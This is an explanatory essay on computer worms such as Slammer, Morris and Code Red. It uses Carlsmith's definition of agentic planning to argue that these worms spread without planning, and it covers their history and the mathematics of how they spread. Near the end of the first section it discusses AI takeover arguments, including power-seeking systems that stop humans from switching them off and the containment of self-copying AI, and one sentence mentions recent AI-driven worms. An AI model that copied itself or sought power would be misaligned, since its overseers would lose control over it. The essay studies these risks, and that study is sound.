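# Computer worms as dangerous replicators that do not plan

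## What a computer worm is and what it would mean for one to plan

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without human help. Worms first drew wide notice in November 1988, when one spread to thousands of machines on the early Internet. Later worms have knocked out cash machines and forced airlines to cancel flights. Most worms have used fixed propagation logic, which is a set of rules for finding and infecting machines that someone writes before release and that does not change afterwards. Such a worm does not analyze its targets or plan its next step.

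The worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, is about as clear an example as there is of a worm that does not plan. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft's database software SQL Server, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain how in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Each infected machine picked an Internet address at random, sent it the whole worm in a single packet of data, and moved on without waiting for a reply. The code was 376 bytes long, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) likened to the length of a paragraph of text. The worm sent the same attack to every address it picked, whether the address belonged to a vulnerable server, an immune one, a machine that was already infected, or nothing at all. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes.

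The people who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine on 23 December 2015 worked very differently. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, the intruders had probably been inside the networks of three regional power companies for more than six months. They stole passwords, moved around as if they were authorised staff, and learned to operate each company's different control system. At one company they found a backup power supply connected to the network and reset it so that the blackout would also hit the company's own premises. They wrote malicious firmware for the devices that pass commands to the substations, so that operators could not restore power remotely even after getting their workstations back. The intruders then opened the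 circuit breakers by hand, through the operators' own screens, because no malicious program caused the outage by itself. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for several hours.

Wrecking those relay devices made sense only as a way to counter something the operators had not yet done, and Slammer has no comparable step.

### Basic terms

Worms and viruses both copy themselves, and newspapers have often confused the two. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Eugene Spafford (1991) defined a worm as a program that can run by itself and send a fully working version of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. NIST, the US standards agency, gives similar definitions in its 2013 guide to malware (malicious software). It also defines a Trojan horse as a program that looks harmless but has a hidden malicious purpose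 and does not copy itself.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Melissa and ILOVEYOU, which spread worldwide by e-mail in 1999 and 2000, relied on people to open what they received. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) still discusses them as worms, of the kind that is slowest to activate. By 2013 most malware combined several methods, and NIST thought the old categories had lost much of their value for people responding to attacks. The categories are still useful for asking how much a program can do without a person.

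A payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as encrypting files. Many worms have none, and Weaver and colleagues call a missing or broken payload by far the most common case. They point out that a worm can usually still spread with a bug in its payload, but a bug in its spreading code usually stops it. Slammer carried no malicious payload, but the traffic from its copies overloaded networks and put database servers out of action, which led to the cancelled flights and cash machine outages.

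To get into a machine, a worm typically needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets an outsider take control. (NIST's online glossary defines the term more broadly, to include weak security procedures.) A patch is a software update that closes a vulnerability. About six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* lists reasons why organisations leave known vulnerabilities open: they may have to test the patch first, or wait for a time when they can take the system down, or the maker may have stopped supporting the software, in which case no patch will come.

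The last term, "replicator", comes from biology and means anything that brings about copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that Richard Dawkins introduced the word to generalise the idea of a gene. Genes, computer worms, and both biological and computer viruses all qualify. A replicator need not do all the copying itself. A gene depends on the machinery of a cell, much as a computer virus depends on someone running the infected program.

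### Autonomy, replication and planning

Autonomy (acting without a human at each step), replication (copying oneself) and planning (choosing actions by working out what they would lead to) are separate properties, and each can occur without the others. They are easy to confuse in Slammer's case, because it acted by itself and multiplied, and the result looked as though something had set out to take over every SQL server on the Internet.

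A thermostat is autonomous, but it does not copy itself or plan. It runs the heating all winter without an operator by closing a switch whenever the temperature drops below the setting.

An old-fashioned computer virus can do little except replicate. An infected program can sit on a disk for years, because the virus copies itself only when somebody runs the file.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plans but does not copy itself. It chooses each move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. It can play with a person requesting every move and placing every stone.

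Slammer was autonomous and copied itself, but it did not plan. The intruders in Ukraine were autonomous and could plan, though they could not copy themselves and reached far fewer targets. Half a year of skilled work got them into three companies, but once inside they could do things that a random packet would not have done.

### Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning

"Working out what actions would lead to" is too loose a definition to settle disputed cases. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives a more careful definition of what he calls agentic planning. A system does it if it makes plans and carries them out "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who thinks about the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts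 it down. The person has a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes, and uses it to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

Carlsmith asks only that a system fit the two-part description closely enough to justify using it to predict the system's behaviour. He does not try to settle whether even people really work like this, which philosophers and psychologists can debate. Suppose a traveller has to be in San Francisco by Friday and the airline cancels her flight. Anyone who knows these two facts can predict that she will look for another flight, without knowing anything about her neurons.

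The standard does not require many of the things people tend to associate with agency. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its goal or maximise expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probability). It also need not plan all the time, have long-term goals, or learn while it runs. Planning in Carlsmith's sense does not require autonomy either, since he says that a system that can only answer questions may count.

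He includes MuZero, another DeepMind program, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to plan its moves. He also includes AlphaGo and, as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling down hills, robots that twitch at random, and forest fires.

The fire is the most useful of these examples for thinking about worms, because it spreads. Carlsmith takes it from the researcher Katja Grace, who uses it to show that many proposed definitions of agency are too broad, because a fire brings about one kind of outcome fairly robustly. It can burn around a wet patch and carry on beyond it. But people predict where a fire will go from the wind, the slope and the dry wood, rather than by working out what it would be best for the fire to burn next.

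He left some cases open in 2021. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out long and flexible strategies, but he could not tell whether it did anything close to representing their distant consequences. He was also unsure about language models like GPT-3. On his account, writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself count as planning. The model would have to use plans to select its own outputs in pursuit of some objective.

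Carlsmith says he prefers "planning" to "agency" partly because people so freely describe machines as "trying" to do things, such as a microwave "trying" to warm soup. Security writers almost unavoidably describe worms the same way, saying that they "try" passwords and "hunt" for victims.

### Applying the test to worms

Slammer fails Carlsmith's test about as clearly as the fire does. It generated each address with a short calculation and kept no record of what had happened at the last one, so it could not act differently after a success than after a failure. It did not skip machines it had already infected or slow down when its own traffic began to clog the networks it needed, though someone who predicted its behaviour from the goal of spreading would expect it to do both. Moore and colleagues found that its copies competed with one another for bandwidth, which slowed the worm's growth.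 The copies also kept transmitting after they had infected nearly every vulnerable machine, which made them easy to notice. The researchers remark that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped at that point and lain dormant for later use.

The 1988 worm, now usually named after its author, Robert Morris, is a harder case. Spafford's step-by-step description includes many conditional steps. Once on a machine, the worm read system files to build a list of other machines it could reach, then shuffled the list. It tried three ways into a remote machine in a set order, and as soon as one worked, it marked that machine as infected and skipped the rest. Between these attacks, it moved through five states. It first collected the names of machines that had a trusting relationship with the current one, then guessed passwords based on users' names, then tried a built-in list of 432 words, then the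 computer's dictionary. In the last state, it kept attacking whatever remained on its list. Throughout, it checked for other copies of itself on the same machine, and some copies shut down if they found one.

One could describe this behavior as gathering intelligence, choosing targets and adapting to circumstances. The description isn't wrong merely because the worm consists of if-then rules. Carlsmith contrasts planning a journey with pulling a hand off a hot stove, which seems like a single if-then in the nervous system, but he adds that all complex cognition breaks down into many simple steps. Whether a worm plans depends on whether its rules add up to a model of consequences and a choice based on that model, not on how many rules it has.

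The Morris worm did not plan. It kept a list of machines and recorded which ones it had infected, but the list held no predictions about what would happen if it attacked one machine rather than another. It chose each next step by a fixed order or a random number, without comparing alternatives. One of its three attacks worked only on VAX computers. On Sun machines, that attack crashed the targeted service without infecting the machine, but the worm had no rule for its copies to stop using it there.

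On the evening after the outbreak, people at Purdue University confirmed that they could protect a machine from the worm by putting a directory with a particular name in its temporary folder. The worm's commands, which Spafford reprints, checked whether a file already had the name that the worm was about to give its own program, and switched to a spare name if so. The check did not count a directory as a file, so the commands kept the first name and could not write the program there, and the infection failed.

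A system that modelled what the name was for would have used the spare name. A single failure like this would not prove much, because planners make mistakes too. But a human intruder who hit this obstacle would have tried something else, whereas every copy of the worm failed in the same place. Someone could predict this failure from the worm's rules, but not from its apparent goal.

Morris could have added a rule for directories and one for any other obstacle he thought of. Each new rule would widen the range of situations in which the worm behaves as a planner would. Carlsmith treats resemblance to human planning as a matter of degree that depends partly on how flexible the models and plans are, so there is no exact number of rules at which a worm becomes a planner. But when a worm's propagation logic is fixed, its author does all the planning before release. When a copy meets something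 the author did not foresee, it has no way to work out a response.

### Strategic awareness, and why the distinction matters

The AI systems that worry Carlsmith most also have strategic awareness. A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could do about as well as a person at answering questions like what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too.

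A worm with fixed rules cannot have strategic awareness, because it makes no plans for a model of the world to inform. It can still do some of what a strategically aware system would do. The Morris worm disguised its process, deleted its files from the disk after loading them into memory, and regularly replaced itself with a fresh copy so that no single process ran long enough to be conspicuous. These were sensible precautions against removal, but the worm had no representation of administrators or of what removal would mean.

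This matters for AI because some of the best-known arguments about catastrophic risk apply only to systems that plan. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes the usual argument, in which capable AI systems develop goals that conflict with human ones, they seek power to achieve those goals, and humanity permanently loses control. One precondition she lists is goal-directedness, by which she means pursuing goals consistently over long periods. Carlsmith's version covers only systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Neither author claims that this is the only way AI could go badly wrong, and Hadshar names deliberate misuse as another. But the argument doesn't cover programs that merely spread, which have already disrupted banks, airlines and government offices. Carlsmith mentions computer viruses only in a footnote,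 as things that lack the relevant kind of agency, and he expects systems that do not seek power to be easier to contain. If he is wrong about that, evidence that an AI system does not plan would not be enough to show that it is safe to let it copy itself.

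## The first self-copying programs and the Morris worm, 1949 to 1988

In 1949, before any self-copying machine existed, the mathematician John von Neumann explained in lectures at the University of Illinois how a machine could build a working copy of itself from a stored description. He later designed one in detail on an imaginary grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the proof that the design could copy itself and published it in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death.

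A machine that builds things from descriptions needs a description of itself to build a copy of itself. If that description is part of the machine, it seems to need a description of itself inside it, which needs another, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one description for two purposes. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates a description without interpreting it, and a controller that runs one and then the other. The machine also holds a tape that describes these three parts but not the tape itself. The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then copy itself the same way.

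This procedure does not require a model of the world. The controller goes through the same steps whether or not there is room for another machine. Von Neumann also noted that the tape can describe an extra device, which the machine then builds too, and that its descendants inherit the instructions. A worm carries its payload in much the same way.

A program can copy itself more easily than von Neumann's machine could, because computers already store programs as data they can copy. To spread, it only has to get a copy onto another computer and get that computer to run it.

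### Creeper and the worms at Xerox

Bob Thomas of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, one of the first programs to move by itself through a network, in the early 1970s. He wrote it for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. Shoch and Hupp (1982) pieced together its history in *The "Worm" Programs* with help from people in the Arpanet community, and warned that their summary was probably not fully accurate. By their account, Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another machine with the same operating system, and move there with its files. It used one machine at a time, so it did not multiply. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes replicated as it moved. A companion program, Reaper, searched the network for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

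John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 Alto computers on one network. Many were idle at night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as a single large computer. They took the word "worm" from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose in a network and nobody can kill it. Shoch and Hupp first described the work in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* in May 1980.

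A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. Every segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy, and the segments regularly sent one another their status. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead, and one of them queried one address after another until an idle machine replied as a replacement. It then sent that machine a request to restart with the worm as its program. The worm could not force itself onto a busy machine. Shoch and Hupp used worms to display a cartoon of the day on people's screens, to run an alarm clock that telephoned users, and to test network connections between up to 120 machines.

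Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight, only to exercise this mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of machines that had apparently crashed. If they restarted one, it ran briefly until the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy of the program had picked up an error while moving between machines and could no longer start properly. Each time a surviving segment recruited a machine, that machine crashed, which left the worm still short of a segment, so it kept searching. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which ones were still running the worm. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that told every segment to halt. The packet stopped the worm, but about 100 machines around the building were left crashed.

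Replacing lost segments is harmless as long as the replacements work, but if they all fail, the worm takes over every idle machine it can reach. Shoch and Hupp found another way for a worm to grow by accident. Suppose a worm has two segments, at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment detects that the other is gone and replaces it, so there are two worms when the cable is reconnected.

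They made the worms more stable by programming segments to exchange more information and to shut down if they repeatedly received nothing from the others. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that could restrict or stop any worm that grew past a set size. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

### Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus

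In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote a small self-copying program to demonstrate to a security seminar. His adviser, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a computer virus. Spafford notes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that people had been writing such programs for the Apple II since about 1980 without calling them viruses.

Cohen also proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector outputs "virus", the program exits without copying itself. If the detector outputs "not a virus", the program infects other files. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist. The proof has the same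 form as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Cohen's argument also applies to worms if "infects other files" becomes "sends itself to other machines".

The proof still allows a detector to recognise every virus that its makers have already studied, or to catch all viruses if its users accept false alarms. Spafford points out that Cohen's formal definition was broad enough to include compilers and text editors. But the proof does mean that defenders can't count on an automatic test to identify each new self-copying program before it runs. In 1988 they had to capture a sample of the Morris worm and take it apart by hand while the worm was still spreading.

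### How the Morris worm got in and found new machines

Few people who ran Internet machines in 1988 had seen a worm. The nearest precedent was an e-mailed Christmas card that brought down IBM's worldwide network in December 1987, but people had to run that program. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm at about 5 or 6 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, MIT and the universities of Minnesota, Maryland and Utah.

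*The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes the weaknesses the worm used, based on three reconstructions of its code. One was a programming mistake in finger, a service that gave out information about a machine's users. It did not check the length of incoming requests, so an overlong request overwrote neighbouring memory and changed what the machine did next. Another was a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail that let testers address a message to a set of commands instead of a person. Many manufacturers and administrators had left it switched on.

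The worm also exploited the way people logged in. Users could list other machines from which to connect without a password, and many used the same password on every machine. Anyone on a machine could read its file of scrambled passwords, so the worm could scramble its own guesses and look for matches without leaving a record in the security logs. Some sites told Spafford that this method quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

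Each copy of the worm found targets using information on the machine it occupied, although Orman (2003) observes in *The Morris Worm* that Morris could perhaps have given it a list of every address on the Internet. It started with gateways, the machines that join one network to another, and went on to machines named in the lists of trusted logins. It also read the files in which users recorded where to forward their mail. Orman explains that these files were useful because a machine where somebody expected to receive mail was probably running a mail program, which on Unix machines was usually sendmail. Copies also tried random addresses on networks they could reach.

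This made the worm much better than Slammer at finding machines it could infect, though each copy read only the files Morris had specified.

### The one-in-seven rule

A machine that runs many copies of a worm slows down, and its users notice. Morris therefore included a check meant to limit the number of copies on each machine. According to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, a new copy first attacked other machines, then looked for an existing copy on its own machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers as a coin toss, and the loser marked itself to exit. One new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and never took part in it afterwards. Spafford calls these copies "immortal".

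To see what the one-in-seven rule does on its own, suppose the rest of the check works perfectly, so that whenever two ordinary copies meet, one exits at once. Suppose also that 28 new copies reach a machine every hour. The rate is illustrative but close to one recorded that night. A machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts through finger in seven and a half hours, or about 30 an hour, though not every attempt would have succeeded.

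On average, 24 of the 28 copies that arrive each hour take part in the check, which leaves only one ordinary copy however many arrive. The other four stay permanently, so the machine has about 5 copies after one hour, 21 after five hours and 49 after twelve. If Morris had made one in a thousand copies permanent instead of one in seven, the machine would most likely still have a single copy after twelve hours.

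Seeley measured the burden on Utah's main computer science machine by its load average, the average number of jobs ready to run. On an ordinary evening this was between 0.5 and 2. A load of 5 noticeably slowed the machine, and a load above 20 slowed it drastically. If every copy kept the processor constantly busy, the imaginary machine would be sluggish after an hour and close to useless after five hours. Real copies paused between tasks, so each added less load.

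According to the federal appeals court that heard his case in 1991, *United States v. Morris*, Morris feared that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He expected the extra copies to disappear when people shut down their machines, which they typically did every week or two. The court found that he had underestimated how often copies would arrive.

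In the same example, a machine that restarts once a week and receives seven copies a week builds up about one immortal copy before the restart clears it. At 28 copies an hour, it receives 4,704 a week, and 672 of them are immortal.

The example also understates the problem by holding the arrival rate constant. Every copy attacked other machines, so as copies accumulated across a network, more of them arrived everywhere. If each copy places seven new copies an hour on neighbouring machines, one of the seven, on average, will be immortal, so the number of immortal copies at least doubles every hour. A group of machines that starts with one immortal copy each would have more than 60 each after six hours.

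Utah's machine failed faster than that. The worm infected it at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. The load reached 5 by 9:21 and 16 by 10:01. Five minutes later, 77 minutes after the first infection, the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, who worked there, killed all the copies at 10:20, but new ones arrived and pushed the load to 27 within 21 minutes. He shut the machine down at 10:49. After it restarted, the load rose to 37 even though he was continuously killing copies.

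### Other faults in the check

Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Seeley treats it as one of several. A copy that lost the coin toss had to do some password guessing before it exited, which Seeley calculated took at least 15 minutes. In the example above, with 24 ordinary copies arriving each hour, about six losing copies would be running at any moment. That number stays steady while the immortal copies accumulate, which supports Spafford's view.

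But Seeley also calculated that a copy attacked at least eight other machines in its minimum lifetime. If more than one in eight of those attacks succeeded, even copies about to exit more than replaced themselves. New copies also started without any record of which machines their parents had infected, so they kept attacking the parent's machine and one another's. Removing the one-in-seven rule would have slowed the build-up but might well not have prevented it.

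Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, put more weight on timing. If several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, each looked for an established copy and found none. They then all tried to become the established copy, and the ones that failed were permanently exempt from the check. The check could also time out on a slow machine, leaving both copies running. It therefore worked less well as the number of copies on a machine grew.

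None of these explanations involves a payload. Spafford found nothing in the code that would deliberately damage a system, and Seeley confirmed that the worm deleted only files it had created. Morris also doesn't seem to have wanted to overload anything. The worm's disguises make sense only if he wanted it to go unnoticed, and reinfection exposed it. Eichin and Rochlis therefore call the faulty check critical to the worm's eventual "failure".

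Seeley allows for a less generous interpretation, that Morris made the check weak on purpose to balance spreading quickly against staying hidden. On either interpretation, he had to decide how freely the copies should multiply, and he caused the harm by setting the rate far too high for the network. The worm at Xerox had done its damage in a similar way, although Shoch and Hupp had an emergency stop and Morris did not include one.

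### How many machines, and at what cost

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the Internet, is poorly supported. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, recalled in a 2005 essay that he was there when somebody guessed that the Internet had 60,000 machines and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them. Graham added that nobody could check, because people got rid of the worm by restarting their machines, which destroyed the evidence. The size of the network is reasonably well supported, since Mark Lottor had reported about 60,000 machines at an engineering meeting a few weeks before the worm.

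Other estimates from people close to the events vary widely. Seeley wrote of "hundreds or thousands" of machines. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer turned system administrator who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and counted about 2,000 within fifteen hours. Spafford put the share at less than 5% in his early conference paper, which would mean fewer than 3,000 machines, but his 2003 retrospective cited estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. Orman estimates at least one machine in 20, and notes that sites fixed their own problems without anyone systematically mapping the worm's spread.

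Extrapolating from individual sites would not have helped much, because infection rates varied so widely. At the research institute SRI, administrators shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half had the worm. Ohio State escaped because all its known machines were of types the worm could not infect. A total of a few thousand infected machines is plausible, but the evidence is not good enough to tell whether it was 2,000 or 6,000.

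The cost is even less certain. The appeals court cited estimates from $200 to more than $53,000 per installation. Stoll estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of the loss was time, which few people recorded. Seeley describes staff across the country working around the clock, long-running jobs lost when machines restarted, and research projects that missed deadlines because their mail was days late. Managers at one institution were so alarmed that they wiped every disk that had been online.

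### How administrators stopped it

Most of the people who stopped the worm were university staff who already knew one another. At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load on their gateway soon after 10 p.m. Eastern time. By 11:40 researchers there had identified two of the worm's routes and begun shutting off other services as a precaution. At 5:54 the next morning Keith Bostic, also at Berkeley, sent out a patch for sendmail.

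The patch left the finger route open, and that afternoon staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines running the repaired mail program. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack by 8:07 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his message about it for more than twelve hours. Two people at Purdue worked it out independently, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the campus. Bostic sent out patches for both programs that evening, but they arrived damaged, and many sites had to wait until the next day.

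Efforts to stop the worm caused much of this delay. Many sites turned off their mail when they heard that the worm was using it, which Eichin and Rochlis consider a serious mistake. The shutdowns held up some critical messages by as much as twenty hours, while the worm could still come in by other routes. Morris had telephoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who anonymously posted brief instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November. The instructions took more than a day to get through, partly because the operators of a mail gateway on the route had shut it down to fight the worm. Spafford's machine was so overloaded that morning that he couldn't read the warning Bostic had sent him. He assumed the problem was a hardware fault and asked for a restart.

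Teams at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed the program by the morning of 4 November, and most sites were back on the network by the 8th. Monitoring equipment detected infection attempts from leftover copies until early December.

### The trial, and what people concluded

The government prosecuted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He did not deny writing and releasing the worm, but argued that he had not intended to cause damage. The jury found him guilty on 22 January 1990. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, but no prison time. The appeals court held that the prosecution had to prove only that Morris meant to access the machines without authorisation, not that he meant to cause a loss. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

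Morris has never explained his motives in public. Spafford was puzzled that so many people, including the president of the main American computing society, felt able to call the worm a prank or a harmless experiment. He pointed out that Morris had given the worm no way to stop and that, according to Cornell's inquiry, comments in the code suggested more sinister possibilities. Still, by 2003 he thought Morris's later conduct tended to support the claim of benign intent, because Morris had finished a doctorate at Harvard, become a professor at MIT, and made no attempt to profit from his notoriety.

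Newspapers and colleagues had described the worm's author as a genius. Spafford disagreed after reading the code, which he found mediocre and full of careless errors. He wrote that its success owed at least as much to luck as to skill, and he could think of several dozen people who could have written a much more virulent version. One of the most obvious shortcomings he saw was a "lack of understanding about propagation and load". He attributed this to ignorance because an author who did not care would not have included a check at all.

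About 50 specialists met at the National Computer Security Center on 8 November. They agreed to keep the reconstructed code to themselves so that nobody could turn it into something worse. Spafford, who knew of at least eleven reconstructions a month later, thought secrecy could only delay this. The specialists also concluded that an informal network of acquaintances had stopped the worm, and recommended a permanent centre for such emergencies. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University soon after another break-in at the end of November.

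Spafford also warned against deliberately making software diverse and incompatible in response to the worm. He argued that this would not keep out a determined attacker and would make it harder for people to help one another. In 2003, though, he credited the variety of operating systems in 1988 with limiting the worm to at most a tenth of the network. By 2003, far more machines ran the same software, and most of their operators had little or no training in maintaining them.

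## Code Red, Slammer and the mathematics of spread, 2001 to 2004

The Morris worm found most of its targets by reading files on machines it had already infected. In 1988, a randomly chosen Internet address would usually have been unused. By 2001, random guessing worked well enough, because more than 350,000 of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses belonged to machines with the same flaw in Microsoft's web server software. A worm that picked addresses at random would reach one of these machines about once in 12,000 attempts, and an infected computer could make that many attempts in about half an hour.

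### The growth equation

Call the number of vulnerable machines N and the number infected so far I, and suppose that each infected machine probes r random addresses per second. Together they send rI probes per second. Each probe has a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine. Some of those machines already have the worm, so only a fraction 1 − I/N of these hits cause a new infection. Multiplying these quantities gives the number of new infections per second, dI/dt:

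dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N), where b = rN/2^32

The constant b is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per second at the start, when almost no others have the worm. Epidemiologists use the same equation for a disease in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver applied it to Code Red in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002).

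While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. The number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/b seconds, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Later, more of the probes reach machines that already have the worm. New infections come fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected, at a rate of bN/4. When 90% are infected, nine in ten of the probes that reach a vulnerable machine find the worm already there. A graph of I against time is therefore an S-shaped curve that starts nearly flat, steepens, and flattens again just below N.

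The number of vulnerable machines, N, determines the worm's speed as well as its final size, because b is proportional to N. If twice as many machines run the flawed program, the number of infected machines doubles in half the time. This is why it matters so much whether everyone uses the same software, as Spafford came to think by 2003.

The equation has no term for skill or judgement. Anyone who knows r and N can predict roughly how the worm will spread, much as people predict a forest fire from the wind and the dry wood.

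The prediction assumes that all infected machines probe at the same rate and that nobody patches or disconnects any machines during the outbreak. It also gives only the average outcome. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in about five of the runs. Outbreaks vary this much because a few lucky hits in the first minutes give a worm a lead that then grows exponentially.

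### Code Red

The security company eEye announced the web server flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm that used the flaw began to spread on 12 July. Two eEye employees, Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret, worked through the night to analyze it and named it Code Red after the caffeinated soft drink they were drinking.

This version spread slowly because its author made a mistake. The worm picked addresses using a formula that generates "random" numbers from a starting value, and every copy had the same starting values. All the copies therefore probed the same addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly repeated the work of older ones. On 19 July a nearly identical version appeared in which each copy started from a different value. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours.

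They worked at CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego, and could watch all traffic to a block containing one in every 256 Internet addresses. The block contained no vulnerable machines, so almost any web request sent there was suspicious. Because the worm probed addresses at random, each infected machine was likely to probe the block within a minute or so.

According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records* (2003), each machine infected with Code Red sent out about six copies per second. With N at 359,000, the formula gives b as 1.8 new infections per hour. Staniford and colleagues got the same value without using the scan rate, by fitting the S-shaped curve to traffic at a single site. At that rate, the worm doubles every 23 minutes and takes 7.1 hours to spread from one machine to half of the 359,000. The CAIDA researchers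 noticed the new version at about 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve passes the halfway point at 16:54, just under seven hours later.

The peak also fits reasonably well. Moore and colleagues preferred a b of 1.6 per hour, for which the equation gives a maximum of about 2,400 new infections per minute. They measured just over 2,000, but a gap in their data then may have hidden a higher peak. The scan rate fits less well. They observed about 11 probes per second from each machine, which would make b about twice as large as either fit. One possible explanation is that several probes went to the same address, because computers repeat connection requests that get no answer.

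The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to switch to flooding the White House website with traffic on the 20th of each month. The code contained the site's numerical address, so the White House avoided the flood by moving the site to a different address. The copies had no rule for looking up the new address, just as copies of the Morris worm had no rule for handling a directory in place of a file.

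Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, with b at only about 0.7. Since b is proportional to N, Staniford and colleagues inferred that fewer than 40% of the vulnerable machines were left, and that owners had fixed the rest. But Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of 10,000 of the originally infected machines daily, and found that only about 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. The share rose to 64% only after the worm had come back. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August. Something besides patching must therefore have slowed the worm, perhaps Internet providers blocking its traffic.

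Many of the owners probably did not know that they had a web server. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, as they would if most were on office desktops that people switched off when they went home. These machines were hard to count because Internet providers often gave a computer a new address each time it connected. Over two weeks in August the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The figure of 359,000 covers a single day, so this problem affects it much less.

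The usual cost estimate, $2.6 billion, comes from the firm Computer Economics and includes Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw from 4 August. Code Red II sent seven in eight of its probes to addresses numerically close to that of the infected machine. This helps a worm spread because neighbouring machines often run the same software, and a worm that has passed an organisation's firewall can reach everything behind it. The growth equation does not cover this case because it assumes that every address is equally likely to receive a probe. Nimda, which appeared in September, spread in at least five ways, including through the back doors that Code Red II had left.

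### Slammer and the 8.5-second doubling time

Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Each infected machine ran 99 scanning processes at once, but together they made only six attempts per second because each attempt took about 16 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting. Slammer's single packet needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed. A connection of one megabit per second could carry about 300 copies per second, and one of 100 megabits about 30,000. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put the early average at about 4,000 copies per second per infected machine. The AI-driven worms of recent years spread far more slowly because a language model has to work out each attack.

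Moore and colleagues reported that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during its first minute. At that rate, growing from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds. On the S-shaped curve, only half the machines are infected by then, and reaching 90% takes another 27 seconds.

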